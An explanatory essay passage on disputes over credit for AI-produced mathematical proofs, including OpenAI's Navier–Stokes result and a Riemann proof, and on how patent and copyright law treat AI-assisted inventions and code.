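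The unit distance proof would probably get an A for autonomy, because OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and did not intervene. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to grade because OpenAI's staff steered the agents during the run, though OpenAI says they did not supply the mathematics. The grade could be an A or a C, depending on whether the agents would have succeeded without this help.

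A grade for autonomy also doesn't show where the approach came from. A model that completed Córdoba's programme without help would get the same A as one that invented its own programme.

### How the Navier–Stokes dispute began

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing fluids that break down under an outside force, but their forces were rough, and the prize problem requires smooth ones. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge tried to extend this work to smooth forces. According to Willison, they worked on it for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, and had their breakthrough on 15 August 2026. They solved the forced Euler problem by showing that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force.

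The rumours that led OpenAI to start its run on 1 September were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, though the company says it realised this only later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rumours were about Anthropic's models solving a Millennium Prize problem, and that OpenAI was curious whether its own models could do the same, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

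Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, two days into the run, to say that the rumour was probably about him and that he would publish soon. He says that in reply he was offered computing time and was asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing.

After Lean accepted its agents' Navier–Stokes proof on 6 September, OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster, believing that they had solved the problem too. It offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. In a message to Alpöge, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair. OpenAI learned only in later conversations that they had solved the forced Euler problem instead.

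The talks went badly, and Buckmaster declined OpenAI's offers. He and Alpöge released their work on 7 September, before making it readable. OpenAI released its proof the next day and recognised their priority on forced Euler. Its own Euler result concerns a fluid with no outside force, so the two sides had proved different theorems.

### What is documented and what is alleged

OpenAI has said on the record that it started work after hearing a rumour about a competitor, that its staff guided the agents, and that it cannot completely rule out an indirect influence from the pair's data. The other disputed points rest on conflicting accounts of private calls, which TNW says no independent process has tested.

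Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says he only remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Both statements could be true if Buckmaster meant the Navier–Stokes paper and Bubeck meant the Euler paper.

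Bubeck also asked on the call why anyone would risk their career by going public. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press.

They also disagree about whether Alpöge was acting as an independent mathematician. Buckmaster describes a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Bubeck says the pair acknowledged using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts made the work look at least partly like an Anthropic project.

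Buckmaster's most serious questions are about Codex, because he and Alpöge had put their unpublished drafts into it throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says OpenAI denied that the model looked up user data but did not answer his question about training.

In its published account, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But the company says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. De-identifying data removes details such as names, which protects users' privacy but can leave a mathematical idea intact.

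*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves that the model trained on the drafts. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether it did, but he said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they admitted, and that "they" could mean the agents.

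His main evidence is the method. He says that almost nobody else was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose that route within days. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, but in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports Bubeck's claim that the model solved its version of the Euler problem by totally different means.

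The similarity may have an innocent explanation. The papers by Córdoba and his colleagues were public, OpenAI's paper cites them, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also told some of the agents to try the versions of the problem that allow an outside force, so those agents did not have to think of that route themselves. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI used private drafts, though OpenAI may still have used them.

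TNW lists the facts that could settle the question, including which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain. As in the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, the company whose conduct is in question holds most of this evidence.

Neither side disputes that others pioneered the approach. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. Córdoba told Howlett, "We’re a little bit in shock."

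### Objections and welcomes

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue, as Tao had in his essay, that companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians use them to develop understanding. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

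The declaration says that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to cite the work that the solutions rely on, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". It accepts that AI could improve and speed up mathematical study. It calls for urgent action but sets no specific rules for companies. By late September, about 8,000 people had signed it.

The Association for Human Mathematics is more hostile to AI. It grew out of about 150 emails that Weinreich received after circulating a draft of his essay. More than 100 mathematicians launched the association on 9 September, and it had about 700 members later that month. Weinreich suggests that departments reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI.

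Others welcomed the results. The European Mathematical Society joined in "admiration and celebration" of the Navier–Stokes proof, but called outsiders' lack of access to the model a major problem. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas about what counts as understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

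That example supports Nguyen's point that understanding can be spread across a community. It is less helpful for assigning credit, because the people who wrote those pages could each explain their own part.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

OpenAI soon had many more results to release. According to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group itself. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten.

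Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality. Hairer had also signed the medallists' declaration. The group can only give advice, and OpenAI said the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal mathematics work.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group wrote its remaining recommendations on the assumption that the companies will continue.

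If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should publish the material others need to study it and help pay for that study. Existing non-profit institutions, not the company, should decide who gets the money.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. Business Standard reports that the company consulted the group and drew on its recommendations. OpenAI followed some of them only in part.

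| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts | No full prompts |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Some summaries; Fakti mentions ten |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | A total of roughly 4,000 problems attempted, which does not give a failure rate |
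| Use a repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository that OpenAI maintains |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results at first |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | A promise of better citations and explanations in future releases |

A week was not long enough to rewrite hundreds of papers or formalise them all, but OpenAI presumably had the prompts on file and could have released them. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the model was given just the problem or also a hint about how to solve it, so they can't judge how autonomous it was.

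OpenAI told Retraction Watch that it had published about half of the results without full verification, Fakti reports. The company plans workshops and conferences to help people understand the results, and says it is considering community-run repositories. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and described the release of so many files at once as a show of power.

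### The Clay prize

Before the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding a Millennium Prize, an approved academic outlet must publish the solution, according to TVP World. The solution must then withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. Altman says the company offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge receive it. They would have been an odd choice because they had not claimed to prove that theorem.

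The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned it down, saying that Richard Hamilton, who had developed the approach, had contributed no less than he had.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the institute. Its president, Martin Bridson, called Alpöge's release "an announcement of historic significance" but told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize and says it will make any award only after formal verification is complete.

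By December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people can read, so the two-year period had probably not started. If a journal published one in 2027, the institute could not make an award before 2029. The institute would also have to decide what general acceptance means. Mathematicians already accept the theorem because they trust Lean, but the rule may have been written for proofs that experts accept after following the argument.

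### Who did what in the Riemann proof?

Dividing the Riemann proof into the same seven contributions shows which parts of Alpöge's account others can confirm.

| Contribution | Who made it | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge and Claude took it up | Public record and Alpöge's timeline |
| Supplying the approach | Stepanov developed the older method, and Alpöge chose to adapt it using theta lifts | Stepanov's published work and Alpöge's word |
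| Finding the argument | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude well ahead towards the end | Alpöge's word |
| Checking it | Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, Rubinstein and others | Published checks that anyone can repeat |
| Recognising its importance | Generations of number theorists | Thousands of theorems that assume the hypothesis |
| Explaining it | Rubinstein, Holtz, Slijepčević's team and others, with help from AI | Their published texts |
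| Paying for the computing | Presumably Anthropic | Alpöge used an internal version of Claude |

The rows on the approach and the argument matter most for a prize, and they depend heavily on the word of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. When a mathematician gives a collaborator most of the credit, readers have some reason to believe it, because the admission is against the mathematician's own interest. That reason is weaker here, since praise for Claude also benefits Alpöge's employer.

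He also has an opposing interest in emphasizing his own role, because the more he contributed, the stronger his claim to the prize. Some of his admissions, such as that he is not yet an expert in parts of his own proof, serve neither interest. They make his account more believable, but they don't show who had which idea.

By his account, the proof would rate C for autonomy and 4 for significance on Feng and colleagues' scales. Dated records of his sessions with Claude would be better evidence than his recollection. They could show whether he or Claude first suggested replacing derivatives with theta lifts, and how much of the argument existed before Claude began to outpace him.

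## Inventorship and copyright

Alpöge could give Claude much of the credit for the Riemann proof without legal consequences, but a US patent examiner would reject an application that listed Claude as an inventor. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years after filing, and the right belongs first to the inventor. Copyright, which restricts copying of texts, pictures and programs, likewise starts with an author. Both systems therefore need a person, and when a result was found by search, it may not be obvious who that person is.

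### The test of conception

In US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (USPTO, 2025) explains the test. The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must include every feature the patent claims and be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to build the invention without extensive research. The inventor must also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise nobody could confirm later that they had it in mind.

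A 1994 dispute over the drug AZT shows how the test for inventorship usually works. Researchers at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with AZT, and government scientists tested the drug on infected human cells. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patents, held that the company's researchers were the only inventors on five of the six patents, because they had the specific idea before the tests confirmed it. With an evolutionary coding agent, the program instead proposes the specific solution, and the person supplies the test for it.

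US courts don't require inventors to know why an invention works, so it matters less if the person doesn't understand the result. Thompson couldn't explain his tone detector's timing, but he could have described the circuit exactly by giving its 1,800 bits. A patent must also teach others to reproduce the invention, which would have been harder because the circuit was so sensitive to its position on the chip. The bigger problem is that he started the search with only a task and a way of scoring attempts, and had no particular circuit in mind.

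In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts accept that an inventor may complete the conception only when an experiment succeeds. But the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) cites a case in which the court found no conception because the inventor hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size but had no reasonable expectation that it would.

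### The DABUS cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested in many countries whether a machine can be an inventor. He says that DABUS, his neural network system, invented two things on its own, a food container with a fractal surface and an emergency light that flashes to attract attention. In July 2019 he filed two US patent applications that named DABUS as the only inventor. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, he argued that naming himself would be a false statement because he had not contributed to the conception.

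The patent office refused both applications, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit upheld the refusals. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in US statutes ordinarily means a human being, and the judges found no sign that Congress had meant anything else. The wording settled the case, so they didn't have to decide whether DABUS had worked alone. They also left open whether people who invent with the help of AI can get patents. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023.

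In December 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that only people can be inventors, as Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules* reports. The court also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to patents on what it produced. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court overturned that decision the next year. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2026, according to SOFTIC. South Africa registered a patent with DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but without examining the substance of the application.

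German and Swiss judges also refused to accept a machine as inventor, but they made it easier to name a person. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court required only a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result, even if that contribution was not inventive in itself. It did not decide whether building or owning the system would be enough, or whether the person must have done something closer to the invention, such as training the system, starting the search or selecting from its results. In its view, no existing system looks for inventions without any human preparation or influence, so applicants can always find someone to name.

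The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) describes a similar solution, in which a person also counts as an inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI's processing, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for the patent. Thaler can therefore be the official inventor of a container, although he insists he did not invent it. He told R&D World that he objects to the German description of him as having "prompted" DABUS.

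### Two sets of US guidance

After *Thaler v. Vidal*, the US patent office had to decide how to treat people who use AI to invent. In its February 2024 guidance, it considered whether the person had made a significant contribution, using the Pannu factors, which courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must be significant compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already known. The office applied this test even to one person working with an AI system, as if the AI were a human collaborator.

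Under the 2024 guidance, giving an AI system a problem was not enough to make someone an inventor, though wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising the value of an output was not necessarily enough either, especially if its usefulness would be apparent to others in the field. Someone could be an inventor for designing or training a system to solve a specific problem, but not for merely owning or overseeing it.

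The office withdrew all of this in November 2025. It reasoned that the Pannu factors are for comparing people's contributions, and AI is not a person. It now regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, that may "provide services and generate ideas". If one person used AI, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test. The Crowell & Moring guide *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (26 November 2026) confirms that this guidance still applies.

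The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see the revision as a change of emphasis, since both versions rely on the same court decisions and the new administration wants examiners to grant patents more readily. The revision probably will have that effect in practice. Taken literally, though, the new test could be harder for someone working alone to meet, because a significant contribution to the idea is no longer enough if the AI supplied the rest.

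Patent examiners will rarely find out whether an invention came from AI rather than the named inventors. The office presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. According to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), applicants have no general duty to disclose their use of AI, although they may have to if it is material to patentability. The hard cases will probably reach the courts later, when a company accused of infringement tries to invalidate a patent.

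### An engineer, an evaluator and a faster circuit

Suppose an engineer wants a faster circuit for multiplying numbers on a chip. She writes an evaluator that checks each candidate's answers and measures its delay and size, then gives an evolutionary coding agent a working circuit to improve. After several thousand attempts, the agent finds a circuit that is 12% faster, with an arrangement of gates she would never have considered. She sees that it is valuable and applies for a patent on that exact arrangement.

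The best argument for naming her as the inventor is that she is the first person to have the complete circuit in mind. She can describe every gate, and nobody else has a competing claim, because the agent is not a person. Inventors are free to use ideas from elsewhere. The patent office quotes an 1853 Supreme Court decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph, which held that it makes no difference whether an inventor gets information from books or from conversations with experts. Her evaluator also determined which designs survived, and a different one might have led to a different circuit or none. If she can't be the inventor, nobody can, and her company may keep the circuit secret instead of publishing it in a patent.

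The argument against naming the engineer as inventor is that the program gave her a finished circuit, whereas Morse's advisers did not give him a finished telegraph. Before the run, she had a goal and a test. She learned the design afterwards, and courts have held that appreciating what someone else made is not conception. If a colleague had designed the same circuit to meet her test, the colleague would be the inventor. It would be odd if she became the inventor by doing the same work with a program instead of a colleague.

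Her lawyers could reply that those court decisions protect a real inventor from someone who takes the idea, and that here there is no one to protect. That would show she wronged nobody, but she would still have to show that she conceived the circuit. The case against her therefore seems stronger if she only wrote the evaluator and recognised a good result.

Her position improves if she adds an idea of her own. For example, she might notice that the new circuit saves time by sharing a signal between two parts, and work out how to do the same in circuits of other sizes. She would then have a good case that she conceived the general version. Lawyers have to examine each claim in a patent separately, so she could be the inventor of the general method even if she did not invent the circuit that inspired it. Dated notes and records of the agent's output would help her prove which ideas were hers.

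The answer also depends on where she applies. The European Patent Office requires her to name a human inventor but doesn't check whether that person devised the invention, as CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* explains.

| Where she applies | What the person must have done | Could she be named for the exact circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conceived the complete invention | Doubtful |
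| Germany | Significantly influenced the overall result | Very likely |
| Switzerland | Contributed substantially to the AI's processing, recognised the invention and applied for the patent | Very likely |
| European Patent Office | The office does not check | Yes |

### Theorems and algorithms

The engineer's circuit is at least the kind of thing patents cover. Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) lists laws of nature, physical phenomena and abstract ideas as excluded from US patents, so nobody could patent the Riemann hypothesis or a proof of it, whoever found them.

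Two Supreme Court cases show how patent law treats algorithms. In 1972 the court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in effect have given its owner control of the algorithm itself. In 1981 it allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber in which a computer used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould. The inventors had claimed only the curing process, so everyone else could still use the equation for other purposes.

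By the same reasoning, AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications is unlikely to be patentable as mathematics, but a chip with a new circuit for carrying it out might be. Google's formula for assigning jobs to machines falls between the two. A patent on the formula would have to claim a specific improvement in how a data centre works, because adding that a computer does the calculation is not enough.

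### Copyright needs a human author

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture and listed his software as the author. The US Copyright Office refused in 2022. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023 and called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright", and an appeals court agreed in 2025, according to Mondaq. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving the appeals court's decision in place.

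The district court rightly argued that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that machines need no such encouragement. The people who pay for the machines may need it, though. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the case covers only an extreme situation, because Thaler claimed that no human had been involved. The case doesn't determine how much a person must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright.

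In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, even if they revise the prompts many times. People can own the copyright in anything they wrote themselves that remains recognisable in the output, and in their creative modifications or arrangements of AI material. The office saw no need for new legislation. The report's conclusions do not bind the courts.

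Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's Copyright Office likewise refused to accept DABUS as an author, but thinks AI-generated work can have copyright. Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court.

### Code that nobody wrote by hand

US copyright law treats a program as a kind of text. It protects how the code is written but not the method the code carries out, so a competitor may write new code for the same algorithm. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* was about a picture, so applying its principles to AI-written code involves some guesswork.

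Carlini has a good claim to copyright in the tests and instructions he wrote for his C compiler, but perhaps in very little of the 100,000 lines that Claude produced from them. The Rust version of Bun is better protected because it closely follows Zig code written mostly by people. The copyright in the Zig code probably covers whatever structure and detail survive in the Rust, just as the copyright in a novel covers translations of it. In a program evolved by AlphaEvolve, the user's code around the rewritten sections keeps its copyright, so the user's evaluator may have stronger protection than the design it helped to find.

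If a company publishes code with no human author, copyright will not stop others from copying it. This also weakens open-source licences that require people to share their changes, because those licences usually rely on copyright. The company can still protect private code as a trade secret, regardless of who or what wrote it, if the code is valuable because it is secret and the company took reasonable steps to protect it. But competitors can still write the same code independently or work it out from a product they bought. A contract can forbid customers from copying the code, though it binds only those who agreed to it. A patent may cover the underlying method if a person conceived it and it is more than an abstract algorithm.

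AI-written code is not always free to use. If a model reproduces a substantial piece of someone's existing program, that person's copyright still applies to that piece.

Anyone who registers a program with the US Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. This is easy for a single picture but would be much harder for a large program that developers and AI agents change every day, because both may have edited the same lines many times.
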